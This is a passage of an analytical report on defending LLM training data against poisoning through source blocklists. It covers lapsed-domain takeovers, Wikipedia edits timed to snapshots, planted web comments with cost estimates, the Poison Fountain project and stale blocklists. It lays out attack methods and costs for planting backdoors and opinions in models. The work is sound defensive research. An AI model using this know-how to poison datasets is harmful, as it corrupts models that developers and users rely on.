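A developer could hold back every domain until a year after it first appeared in a crawl, and then admit its pages, including the older ones, if it hadn't appeared on any blocklist in the meantime. This delay is practical because a page from a new company's website can usually wait for the next training run, whereas mail from that company has to arrive promptly to be useful.

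A year would have been long enough to detect the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* dates the first sites of the current type to the summer of 2023, and Viginum exposed them in February 2024. DFRLab described the move to news-pravda.com within a few months. But investigators noticed this network because it published enormous amounts of text. Seven domains with 37 pages each might go unnoticed for ten years.

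A patient attacker could also register the seven domains early, pay another $70 at the assumed price for a second year, and keep the sites harmless until the waiting period ended. Alternatively, the attacker could buy expired domains that were already old enough or open free blogs on an established platform. To cover the blogs, the developer would have to apply the waiting period to each host or blog.

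Holding back pages from new domains would reduce the amount of training data only modestly. If domains less than a year old supplied 5% of the pages in a snapshot, which is only an assumption, the developer would hold back about 105 million of the 2.1 billion pages in the June 2026 crawl. In a dataset that pooled ten yearly snapshots of that size, those pages would be 0.5% of the total, because the domains that were new in earlier snapshots would by then be at least a year old.

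The loss would mostly affect recent subjects. A new local newspaper, the documentation for a new programming tool or a health agency's site about a new outbreak might contain facts that no older domain has. The developer could admit some of these sites early after a person had checked them, but that would favor organizations that are easy to verify, while others, such as a new gardening site, would have to wait the full year.

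## Poison on websites with a good reputation

A year's wait doesn't keep out poisoned text on a site that has been online for twenty years. An attacker can get text onto such a site by taking over its domain when the owner lets it lapse, by posting as a visitor, or by finding an owner willing to help. The poisoned text then comes from a domain that a developer has good reason to trust. This is the main problem for premise 1 of the argument for source exclusion, that bad text comes mostly from sources a developer can identify.

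### Domains that change hands

Domain owners rent their names, usually for a year or a few years at a time. When an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this lets an outsider tamper with a dataset after its publication. They studied ten collections of pictures, most with captions. To avoid storage costs and copyright problems, publishers of such collections distribute a list of web addresses, and users download the pictures themselves. Whoever controls an address on the day of the download decides what the user receives. The researchers call this attack split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user get different content from the same address.

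In 2022 they looked up every domain on the lists and counted those that no longer existed. They also worked out how much of each dataset an attacker could control by buying $1,000 worth of lapsed domains. The table shows four of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On lapsed domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
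| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Older datasets tended to be more exposed, but COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release. It had taken nearly a year to compile, and by then 0.1% of its pictures were on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

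To find out whether anyone still used these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, logged every request for a picture, and answered with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target labels, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, with copies of one unrelated picture. A model trained on this altered copy gave the attacker's label to 60% of the chosen pictures. The researchers also searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none. The only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements on it.

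Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers list each picture's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The user's software can then discard pictures that don't match. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and the researchers added an optional check to the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. The check stops the attack completely, but it also discards many harmless pictures, because site owners resize and re-encode pictures for ordinary reasons. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the dataset CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the original files. A user who turns on the check therefore loses 62% of the pictures that are still available.

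Text from Common Crawl doesn't have this weakness, because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves and a website's new owner can't alter an existing snapshot. But the new owner can change what the next snapshot contains for that site, and the new pages will appear under the old name, with the old site's incoming links and any rating it had earned.

A developer could look for changes of domain ownership in registration records, as Carlini and colleagues did. If a domain lapses completely and someone registers it again, the registry gives it a new creation date. Counting a waiting period from that date, instead of from the domain's first appearance in a crawl, would hold back the new owner's pages. But the creation date doesn't change in a private sale, or when a registrar auctions an expiring name before the registry deletes it, as often happens, so the check would miss those takeovers. The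 domain's entry in the filter would also need its own date, so that the filter kept the previous owner's articles.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Some of the most trusted sites on the web, such as Wikipedia, let visitors add and edit text. Developers usually train on the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes, twice a month for the English edition, rather than on the live site. Wikipedia's volunteers undo vandalism in two and a half hours on average, but a false edit that is online when a snapshot is taken stays in the snapshot after they have removed it from the site.

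Carlini and colleagues call an attack timed to that moment frontrunning. Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. Roughly 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From this they estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles, though limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive accounts would keep a real attacker well below that. The researchers made no edits themselves, so the estimate rests entirely on past snapshots and edit histories.

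Smaller editions of Wikipedia were often easier to poison than the English one. This was true for 22 of the 35 other languages examined, and the highest estimate was that 25.3% of articles could be poisoned. Datasets in those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

A blocklist doesn't help here, because no sensible list would name Wikipedia as a bad source. Developers who do exclude it from a crawl, as RefinedWeb's did, generally expect to add a separate copy later. Carlini and colleagues instead suggest defenses based on timing. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, about 89.5% of them would be safe from a single badly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would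 cut the vandalism left after five minutes to about a fifth.

Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper appeared, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. Developers can act without waiting for one, because Wikipedia's edit history is public. Their software can compare the snapshot with the same articles a week later and drop whatever editors have removed. Neither this comparison nor the official delay would catch a subtle falsehood that no editor notices.

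Most of the web lacks even this protection. Common Crawl has no trusted earlier version of each page and no editors who review changes. Carlini and colleagues conclude that for such datasets, "any notion of which domains to trust is ad-hoc at best."

### Comments under other people's articles

Few sites have as many people checking visitors' contributions as Wikipedia does. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment that an outsider posts on an ordinary page would reach a training set. Their method, which they call HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

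P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured)

"Injectable" means a visitor can add text to the page. "Captured" means the added text remains after a crawler copies the page and software extracts its main text. "Not filtered" means the page then passes the developer's filters.

The researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 snapshot for signs of a comment system and found one on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, in their own copies of the pages and posted nothing on live sites. They then ran the pages through extraction software and the filters from Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3.

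| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---:|---:|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. Across all stages, the probability p that a page the attacker tries ends up in the dataset is about 0.13%. An attacker who wants n poisoned pages in the dataset has to try n/p pages. For the 250 documents that sufficed in Souly's experiments, that is 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

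Most of those attempts would fail immediately, because the formula assumes that the attacker tries pages at random and 96.6% of pages have no comments. On pages that do have comments, about 4% of planted comments survive the remaining stages. An attacker who looked for comment sections first would need to plant only about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the dataset.

Posting poisoned comments may be harder than the simulation assumes. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 (23%) accepted posts from people without an account. Spam filters and moderators would also delete some of the poisoned comments, and a simulation on stored pages can't measure how many. The estimate also covers only one public pipeline, and companies that run their own crawlers may collect and filter pages differently.

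The attacker might also need more than 250 comments because comments are short. The 250 documents in Souly's experiments held 420,000 tokens, while 250 comments of 37.5 words hold only about 12,500. If the backdoor depends on the amount of poisoned text as well as the number of documents, the attacker might need more than thirty times as many comments. Graf and colleagues didn't train a model on so few comments, so the 190,000 attempts are best treated as a lower estimate for that attack.

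The poison itself hardly affected whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite failed comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the pass rate didn't improve significantly. Both results suggest that whether a page passes depends mostly on the content around the comment. The English filter, for example, presumably rejects a German article whatever a visitor has written under it.

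The rules on web addresses include blocklists, but Graf and colleagues give no separate figure for them. A blocklist would stop a poisoned comment only if the whole site was already listed for another reason, and an attacker can avoid most of that risk by choosing reputable sites.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison shows roughly how much of the crawl is exposed, but it is not a forecast. To poison 0.13% of a snapshot with 2.1 billion pages, an attacker would have to comment on all 71 million pages with comment sections.

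### Why advertisements don't work

Graf and colleagues applied the same analysis to advertising and found that text in ads doesn't reach the dataset. Ads otherwise seem an easier way to put text on thousands of reputable pages, because anyone can buy space through an advertising network without asking the site's owner.

Common Crawl saves a page's code without running the scripts that fetch the advertisements. On 330,567 pages with more than a million advertising slots, 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. When a different crawler ran the scripts on 10,000 pages, three quarters of the slots loaded their content in separate frames, whose text doesn't become part of the page. Another 5.6% contained text, all of it either topic suggestions that Google generates automatically or stray code.

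Advertising networks isolate their content for their own reasons, so this protection is accidental. It covers only advertisements that a network serves automatically. A sponsored article that a newspaper publishes as ordinary text is extracted the same way as the newspaper's own reporting. Graf and colleagues left such articles out of their analysis because the publisher controls them.

### From surviving comments to a changed model

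Comments that reach the dataset still have to affect the model. In the training runs by Graf and colleagues, planted comparisons made up 0.1% of the tokens and shifted their 1.3-billion-parameter model by 19.0 points. The shift was 2.6 points after instruction tuning.

The model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.1% of them would take 52 million tokens, or roughly a million comments of 50 tokens each. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, getting that many comments into the dataset would take nearly 800 million attempts on random pages. The lowest poisoning rate in the study, 0.001%, corresponds to about 10,000 surviving comments and 8 million attempts. Poisoning at that rate moved the same model by 11.2 points before instruction tuning and by 2.3 points afterward. The smaller campaign therefore affected the finished model almost as much as one a hundred times larger, although both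 effects were modest, at two or three points.

Comments laid out like a chat transcript, with labels for the user and the assistant, had the strongest effect, but a filter could easily recognize them. Comments without any labels still shifted the largest model by 18.2 points, but this effect disappeared after instruction tuning (a shift of −0.3 points). Comments marked as questions and answers still produced a shift of 2.2 points after instruction tuning.

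Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes certain kinds of poison. When Graf and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite poisoned pages, 65.3% kept the planted claim about a company, but only 1.2% kept the random characters needed for a gibberish backdoor. The 250-document result comes from this kind of backdoor. A pipeline that rewrites everything might therefore block the attack that needs the fewest documents but still let most planted opinions through.

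### Treating comments differently from articles

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to how developers process pages. Extraction software could remove comments or filter them separately from the article. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare snapshots of the same page and treat text that visitors added between them as riskier.

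Removing comments would lose the least on a news site or a personal blog, where the article is usually the main reason to keep the page. On a forum, the visitors' posts are the content, so removing them all would amount to excluding the forum.

If 3.4% of pages have comments and 23% of those are open to anyone, excluding pages that accept anonymous posts would remove only about 0.8% of a snapshot, or 16 million of the 2.1 billion pages in the June 2026 crawl. But if an attacker had placed 6,300 comments on those pages, the rule would remove more than 2,500 harmless pages for each poisoned one. Many would be from small blogs like the gardening site, whose owner kept WordPress's default settings and never thought about moderation. Giving such pages less weight instead of excluding them would limit that loss but let some of the poison through.

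Site owners can reduce the risk by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, and reviewing repetitive comments. WordPress appeared on 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings in WordPress could protect many sites whose owners never change the defaults. Owners already have reasons to remove spam, but little reason to look for a polite comment that recommends one printer over another.

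Some people already coordinate false posts on trusted sites. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group called r/poison, which had 46,000 followers by August 2026. Similar false posts once led the AI summary in DuckDuckGo's search engine to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This example concerns search results, so it doesn't show that the posts changed any model's weights. A developer could exclude everything in r/poison without losing anything of value, but its members can post in other Reddit groups. Excluding all of Reddit would remove a large amount of ordinary conversation.

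### Owners who cooperate

An attacker doesn't need to get past moderators if the website's owner helps. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, openly asks for this help. It supplies an endless stream of faulty text and code, which website owners pass on to crawlers that collect training data. The project's organizers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and want to damage it, according to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. An anonymous member told The Register that the people involved work for major American AI companies.

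*Anti-AI in the Wild* traced what happened to the project. A participating site's server sends crawlers' requests to the project's feed, which produces a new document every time. Other visitors get the usual pages, so a person who rates the site's reliability would find nothing wrong. The site's incoming links would look normal too. A developer could find the poison by sampling the site's pages from the crawl snapshot, which contains what the crawler received.

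The researchers checked 322 documents from the feed by hand, and 68% had at least one serious error, such as an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. The public filtering rules used to prepare training data for StarCoder2, a family of code models, accepted 93.6% of the feed's code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the feed's ordinary text passed, depending on the filtering pipeline. The filters reject text mainly for its layout, since none of them tests whether a statement is true or a program works.

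There is little sign that many website owners have joined. The researchers collected 173 possible addresses from Reddit and narrowed them to eight that users had identified as public sources of poisoned or meaningless text. In Common Crawl's six snapshots from January to June 2026, they found 14 documents from Poison Fountain, all from the developer's address. The one independent deployment they could check wasn't in the archive. The developer had also written more than half the posts in the project's Reddit group.

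That is reasonable evidence that the project had reached few training sets by mid-2026, but the researchers found sites through public announcements, so they could easily have missed owners who joined without telling anyone. They also couldn't search the crawl for known passages, because the feed almost never repeats an error. They didn't train a model on the text either, so the effect of even large amounts is unknown.

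Other site owners set traps that feed crawlers endless meaningless pages to waste their time. Common Crawl had stored 495 distinct pages from one such trap, Nepenthes, and one page from an earlier crawl had reached FineWeb, a widely used training dataset. Another 4,353 documents came from two sites run by the developer of a similar program, Iocaine. These sites supplied 88.5% of the output the researchers verified in the 2026 snapshots, and three other addresses supplied the rest.

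A blocklist with five entries would therefore have removed all of those documents. Premise 1 holds almost perfectly for projects whose operators publish their own addresses, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends that developers use such announcements as a warning. Blocking these sites would also remove little good text. If a site sends crawlers only poison, the snapshot contains none of its real articles except those the crawler copied before the owner joined. But owners who wanted to cause damage would have good reason to stop making these announcements once they knew that developers were reading them.

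Crawlers also collect text from sites without an established reputation. IETF's *Feeding the Crawlers*, a set of slides about an experiment, describes a website for an invented company that offered bots an unlimited supply of text. The site served a billion requests in five months, and five bots made more than three quarters of them. These figures measure only crawling, and the bots' operators may have discarded all of the text before training.

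A false page can also affect chatbots without any training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article about tech reporters' skill at eating hot dogs on a personal website. Leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. Although the post's title refers to training data, that is far too fast for training, so the chatbots must have found the page through a live search. A company could have blocked the site from its search, but only after someone noticed a problem with an ordinary personal website.

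### How Google treats the same problem

Search engines have a similar problem, because spammers want to exploit a trusted site's search ranking much as poisoners want to exploit its inclusion in a dataset. In March 2024, Google added two relevant policies to its search spam rules.

Google's policy on expired domain abuse covers people who buy a lapsed domain and use its old reputation to promote content of little value. One of its examples is casino material on what used to be a school's website. The policy allows a new owner to use an old domain for an honest new site. A training filter could be stricter and hold back every domain that has lapsed and been re-registered, because the delay wouldn't reduce the new owner's traffic.

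Google's policy on site reputation abuse covers outside content that appears on an established site mainly to exploit its ranking, such as a page of payday loan reviews on an educational site. Google can act against that part of the site and leave the rest alone, which avoids most of the loss from excluding a whole domain. The policy exempts forums and comment sections where visitors post in the ordinary way, and Google handles spam there under a different rule.

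Even this narrower approach has caused disputes over false positives. Publishers complained that Google was demoting legitimate commercial content, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into how the policy affected them. Those publishers could see their traffic fall and object, unlike the owner of a site that a training filter excludes.

Google's policies would also fail to stop much of the poison. Crawlers can still download a page that Google ranks very low, and a site that sends faulty text only to AI crawlers may look normal to Google's search crawler. Both policies also require examining the content, since a former school's domain name doesn't reveal whether the new owner runs a casino site or a museum. Although Google has far more information about links and site histories than most AI developers, it doesn't rely on a domain's reputation alone.

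### What an entry for a source can stop

Source exclusion can work against a lapsed domain if the developer learns that the domain has changed owners before using the new pages. All the new text comes from the new owner, so a blocklist entry that starts on the date of the change removes the poison and keeps the old articles. Source exclusion can also work against owners who deliberately serve poison, if they announce it or someone finds it in a crawl.

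Excluding whole websites can't work against a false edit on Wikipedia, because the developer wants the rest of the site. For planted comments, the difficulty is identifying the sites that contain them. Suppose that 250 planted comments survive on 250 sites with 60 pages each. Excluding those sites would remove only 15,000 pages, less than a thousandth of one percent of a snapshot and too few for any developer to miss. But nothing in the sites' history distinguishes them from millions of others, so the developer would first have to find the comments by examining the text. The developer could then delete the comments and keep the sites.

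An allowlist has the same gap if its sites accept comments. A developer could restrict it to sites where the owner writes or approves everything, such as scientific journals and government agencies. Outsiders would then have almost no way to insert poison, but the model would learn very little from forums, question-and-answer sites or any other place where people without their own website can write.

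## Out-of-date lists and dated web pages

Websites change hands, so a correct judgment about a source holds only for a certain period. Premise 3 of the argument for source exclusion requires the list to be correct for the date the crawler copied the page. A list can fail to meet this requirement because its operator adds entries too late, keeps them too long, or stops maintaining it.

### Entries added too late

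The best measurements of delay come from phishing, because phishing sites do harm quickly and many people look for them. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, studied 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024. Most came from the list of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. Half of the domains on that list were added within 42 days of registration, but some took much longer, which raised the average to 277 days.

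Part of this delay passed before attackers controlled the sites. The researchers classed about a third of the domains as legitimate sites that attackers had broken into, and for these the count starts when the original owner registered the name. For domains that attackers registered themselves, the median delay was 16 days and the average was 206.

The delay also depended on which organization a site imitated. The median was 1.4 days for sites posing as the US Postal Service and 440 days for sites posing as Microsoft. Lim and colleagues suggest that closer monitoring may explain the quick detections. A site that publishes poisoned text for crawlers needn't imitate anyone, so no company has a similar reason to look for it.

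Other lists added the same domains later than APWG did:

| Blocklist | Median delay behind APWG (days) | Average delay (days) |
|---|---:|---:|
| PhishStats | 2.3 | 141.9 |
| Malware-filter | 3.7 | 255.6 |
| OpenPhish | 4.1 | 257.9 |
| PhishTank | 4.4 | 167.7 |
| Phishing.Database | 64.4 | 388.5 |
| Phishunt | 930.8 | 676.1 |

The averages are probably too high. The researchers began collecting APWG's list in July 2021 but didn't begin collecting the others until May 31, 2024. If APWG and Phishunt had both listed a domain in November 2021, and Phishunt still listed it on May 31, 2024, Phishunt's entry would look about 930 days late. The medians of two to four days are more believable, at least for the first four lists.

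No single blocklist is always the first to list a domain, either. Affinito, Botta and Sperotto presented *Unveiling Domain Blocklist Performance*, with preliminary results on 13 domain blocklists, at RIPE 89, a 2024 meeting of network operators. In one example, a domain appeared on PhishTank ten days before Spamhaus's domain list. In another, Spamhaus listed the domain 11 days before PhishTank did.

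A decade earlier, malware lists were often slow to add domains. In *Paint it Black*, Kührer, Rossow and Holz examined the network traffic of more than 300,000 malware samples from 2012 onward and checked when public blocklists added the domains the malware contacted. The specialized lists from Abuse.ch, a security project, added 80.2% of their matching domains within a week. UrlBlacklist, a general list, took more than a month to add 53.5% of its matches, and MW-Domains took at least 30 days to add 39.7%. The true delays may be longer, because a domain could have been active before the researchers first saw it.

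These figures also leave out domains the lists never added. For eight of the 13 malware families in the study, the 15 public lists combined contained less than 20% of the known domains.

When a blocklist is used to filter email, a late entry is a serious failure because the recipient may already have clicked on the link. A developer filtering training data has more time. If a crawler copies a hostile site in March 2025 and training starts in March 2026, an entry added at any point in those 12 months, even after a delay of 277 days, is early enough, provided the developer applies it to the older snapshot. The larger risk for training data is that nobody ever lists the site.

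### Entries kept too long

Lewis and Sergeant advise DNSBL operators to treat listings as temporary and let them expire unless the reason for them persists. In their experience, the error rates of some automated lists rise as the last detection gets older. They also warn that an entry can outlast a change of ownership.

In 2016, José Manuel Giner reported that more than 400 of the 1,024 internet addresses he had bought the month before were on SORBS, a large DNSBL, apparently because the previous owner had used them for spam between 2013 and 2015. SORBS removed the entries after Giner contacted Proofpoint, the security company that owned it. Ursin (2016), replying to Giner in *We bought a /22 and +400 IPs are listed in SORBS*, had already stopped using SORBS because almost all the mail it blocked was legitimate.

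Affinito and colleagues compared saved copies of their 13 lists from March 2020 to August 2024. Some lists contained domains whose registration had expired up to 4,000 days earlier, or about 11 years. Four of the 13 were categories of the Toulouse collection, UT1: malware, phishing, cryptocurrency and denial-of-service attacks. The researchers found that the Toulouse lists rarely changed, based on the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which measures how much two copies of a list have in common:

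2 × (entries in both copies) / (entries in the first + entries in the second)

A result of 1 means the copies are identical. A large list can score close to 1 despite frequent small updates, like those Abadji and colleagues described for UT1's adult category, because the updates change only a small share of its entries. But phishing sites come and go quickly, so a phishing list with little turnover probably consists largely of old entries.

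Kührer and colleagues found signs of neglect in two general lists. At least 77% of the malware domains on UrlBlacklist and 57% of those on Shallalist were unregistered, parked (showing only advertisements) or controlled by security organizations. UrlBlacklist had 127,745 entries, and its maintainers had removed only 281 in 824 days.

Lists of misinformation sites go out of date too. Carragher and colleagues checked several published lists for domains that no longer worked or were parked. Media Bias/Fact Check maintains its ratings continuously, while the other lists in the table date from research and journalism after the 2016 US election.

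| List | Domains | Dead or parked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Media Bias/Fact Check, rated sites | 3,227 | 4% |
| Media Bias/Fact Check, "questionable" sites | 426 | 16% |
| Snopes | 55 | 32.5% |
| Politico | 83 | 56% |
| Research blocklist | 359 | 56.5% |
| BuzzFeed | 55 | 65% |

The 4% figure makes maintenance look more effective than it is because that row includes many reliable news sites, which tend to last. The 16% figure for questionable sites is a fairer comparison with the older lists, and the gap is still large.

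A developer filtering training data may still need blocklist entries for dead domains, even though a mail server has little use for them. A misinformation site that closed in 2019 still has pages in the web snapshots from 2017 and 2018, and a company can train a model on those pages today. An operator who removes dead domains to keep a list current for web users therefore makes it less useful for filtering old snapshots.

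An old blocklist entry removes good text when it covers pages published under a different owner. Domains change owners often enough for this to matter, and Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders can buy expired ones. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) describes a collection of website privacy policies spanning more than 20 years. Its developers had to remove many policies that belonged to companies that park expired domains. GoDaddy's policy appeared on 7,092 domains and HugeDomains' on 2,275.

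A website's pages can also be harmless before it is listed. Of the malware domains on Abuse.ch's lists, 58.6% had appeared in records of internet lookups before they were listed, on average 334 days earlier. Kührer and colleagues think these domains were more likely harmless at first than malicious all along. A developer who excluded a listed domain from every earlier snapshot could lose a year or more of ordinary pages.

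### Lists that stop working

Running a DNSBL takes a lot of work, and operators sometimes give up. The Abusive Host Blocking List (AHBL) ran from 2003 until March 29, 2014, when its operator shut it down and removed its data, according to Vamsoft's *DNSBL AHBL shuts down* (2014). Mail servers kept querying it. In December the operator, Brielle Bruns, gave a final warning, which *Reminder* (2014) reprints. From January 1, 2015, AHBL answered every query with "listed".

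Bruns gave the reason in a notice that Dennis copied to a forum for server administrators in *Must remove dnsbl.ahbl.org from external spamlist*. The queries still used too many resources, and Bruns saw no justification for serving people who "refuse to properly maintain their mail servers".

In CircleID's *When DNSBLs Go Bad*, John Levine, who wrote the standard description of how DNSBLs work, defends shutting down a list by making it list everything. An operator who wants to close a list first tells its users and then empties it, but neither step reduces the queries much, because many mail servers run for years without anyone checking them. Levine also tried long delays and directed queries to nonexistent name servers, with no more success. He once opposed listing everything, but came to think it might force administrators to fix their software.

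Levine's own experience gives little support for that hope. He runs a small DNSBL and had for several years answered "listed", with an insulting error message, to queries that misspelled its name, but the queries kept coming. As far as he knew, AHBL's change hadn't helped much either.

Lewis and Sergeant say that an operator must never list the entire internet. Tens of thousands of sites may use a popular list without monitoring it, so a sudden change can stop all their incoming mail. They recommend at least a month of warnings, followed by a shutdown in which queries slow down and then fail without producing a listing. The operator should also keep the list's domain name registered indefinitely, so that a later owner can't start listing everything.

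The damage is often too small for an administrator to notice. Word to the Wise's *AHBL Wildcards the Internet* (2015) explains that many servers use a DNSBL only to add points to a spam score. A message in *Spam filter on this list* (2015) gives an example from a mailing list for software users, where AHBL's answer added 2.7 of the 7.3 points that got a legitimate message marked as spam.

SORBS failed in the opposite way. Its founder, Michelle Sullivan, announced in *sorbs is gone* (2024) that Proofpoint was retiring the list and would soon empty its data files. *Status of dnsbl.sorbs.net* (2024) quotes a Proofpoint statement confirming that the company had shut the list down on June 5, 2024. heise online's *Blocked out* reports that the servers stopped answering queries, but people who downloaded the list received files with no entries.

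One of those users was HetrixTools, a service that tells customers when their addresses appear on blocklists. Its log, HetrixTools (2024), shows that on June 6 its software accepted an empty list as valid, treated the missing entries as removals, and marked customers' addresses as delisted. The staff assumed the fault was temporary and restored the previous day's copy. They learned two days later that SORBS had closed.

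A list can also fail because someone else takes over its network addresses or domain name. After the operator of the DNSBL blackholes.us shut it down and gave up its addresses, a registry assigned them to another company. Goldsmith (2009), in *Check your email servers*, reports that the new holder grew tired of receiving queries meant for the old list and set up a server that gave them all the same answer. In 2021 Cisco let the domain of SpamCop, a working DNSBL, expire. The domain then pointed to a parking service, and mail servers treated its replies as listings, according to TechRadar's *Cisco antispam tool blocks thousands of emails following domain registration blunder*.

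For training data, an empty list would be more dangerous than one that matched every domain. The developer would notice immediately if the list removed the whole dataset. An empty list would be harder to notice because source lists remove so little text, even when they work, that the dataset would be almost its usual size.

Levine recommends that mail servers test a list automatically every week. By convention, every working DNSBL of IP addresses lists the test address 127.0.0.2 and doesn't list 127.0.0.1. If a server gets any other combination of answers, it should stop using the list. A developer could run a similar test with a few domains that should be on the list and a few that should not, and also compare the number of entries with the previous copy. Either check would have alerted HetrixTools to the SORBS failure.

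These tests wouldn't reveal that a downloaded copy is old, because a copy works just as well after its source has closed. *NELA-GT-2019* (2020), a dataset of news articles, carried over labels from its previous edition. One set came from OpenSources, a rating site that no longer existed, and two others came from organizations that had stopped updating theirs. The dataset's combined reliability label was safer because it used only Media Bias/Fact Check, but anyone who used those three sets was relying on old judgments.

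### Snapshots from many years

A developer needs to know whether a source was bad on the date of each snapshot, and large datasets cover many years. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) gives the date ranges of three widely used datasets: 2013 to 2025 for FineWeb-Edu, 2013 to 2022 for DCLM, and 2013 to 2024 for Nemotron-CC. The study found that the pages' length, wording and topics shifted steadily over time, partly because the crawler's coverage changed.

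The turnover can be fast. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) compared a 2024 crawl of pages in seven South Slavic languages with a similar crawl from 2021 and 2022. Only about 20% of the earlier texts were still present, and 82% of the later texts were new. Machine-generated sites also made up a far larger share of the later crawl than of the earlier one.

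Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues inspected the largest domains by hand and excluded those that consisted mainly of machine translation, automatically generated text or badly garbled characters. A list made this way in 2021 would have missed any site that started later, and applying the 2024 list to the older crawl could remove pages collected before a site changed. For the earlier crawl, the team inspected domains in only two of the seven languages, so some of the apparent decline in quality may come from the more thorough inspection of the later crawl.

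An invented example shows how the date of a blocklist affects which pages it excludes. A local newspaper publishes at its own domain until 2019, when the registration lapses. A content farm buys the domain in 2022 and fills the site with machine-written articles. A blocklist operator adds the domain in early 2023 and removes it in 2025. In 2026, a developer builds a dataset from snapshots that include the newspaper's articles from 2016 and the farm's pages from late 2022 and late 2023.

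| List the developer applies | Newspaper, 2016 | Farm, late 2022 | Farm, late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated copy from 2023 | Removed (wrong) | Removed (right) | Removed (right) |
| Undated copy from 2026 | Kept (right) | Kept (wrong) | Kept (wrong) |
| Listing with dates, 2023 to 2025 | Kept (right) | Kept (wrong) | Removed (right) |
| Same listing, extended back to the 2022 purchase | Kept (right) | Removed (right) | Removed (right) |

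The 2023 copy excludes the newspaper's articles, which may be the only detailed record of the town's council meetings and school sports. The 2026 copy keeps them but also lets in all the farm's pages. A newer list is therefore not always better for older snapshots. UrlBlacklist almost never removed entries, so it would act like the 2023 copy for years, while a list with short expiry periods would soon act like the 2026 copy.

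### Matching a listing to the crawl date

A filter that uses dated entries removes a page only if

(listing date − margin) ≤ crawl date ≤ end date

The margin allows for the operator's delay. If a new owner caused the problem, the margin should reach back to the date the domain changed hands, as in the last row of the table. If an intruder took over an established site, reaching back to the last change of ownership would remove far too much. The developer would have to estimate when the intrusion began, or accept a margin of a few weeks.

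The end date also needs care, because the list's operator may remove an entry automatically or on request while the same people still run the site. The developer in the example should check whether the content farm was no longer running the site by 2025 before accepting pages from after that date.

Dated lists are practical to build because a developer only has to save a copy of each list at regular intervals. Kührer and colleagues downloaded most of their lists every three hours for up to two years. One list, the ZeuS Tracker, covered domains that controlled a well-known banking malware. It held 759 domains at the end of the study and had removed 8,042 others, so a developer with only the final copy would lack 91% of the domains that had been on the list.

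Past versions are harder to reconstruct if nobody saved copies, but archives can sometimes help. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* used the Internet Archive to recover monthly versions of robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what they may copy from a site, for 19 large sites going back to 2016. Any public blocklists the archive saved could provide similar histories. For reputation scores, the web graphs by Kondrup and colleagues are a useful model. Each of their eight graphs comes from a particular month of Common Crawl, so a developer can match a score to the pages from the same month.

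The relevant date is when the crawler visited the page, which can be years after the page was written. A content farm might republish a newspaper's old articles to make its site look established. A developer can't trust a 2016 date on such a page, because the farm controls the page and could have changed both the date and the text. These copies are also a reason to apply the source list before deduplication, which might otherwise keep the farm's version and discard the newspaper's original.

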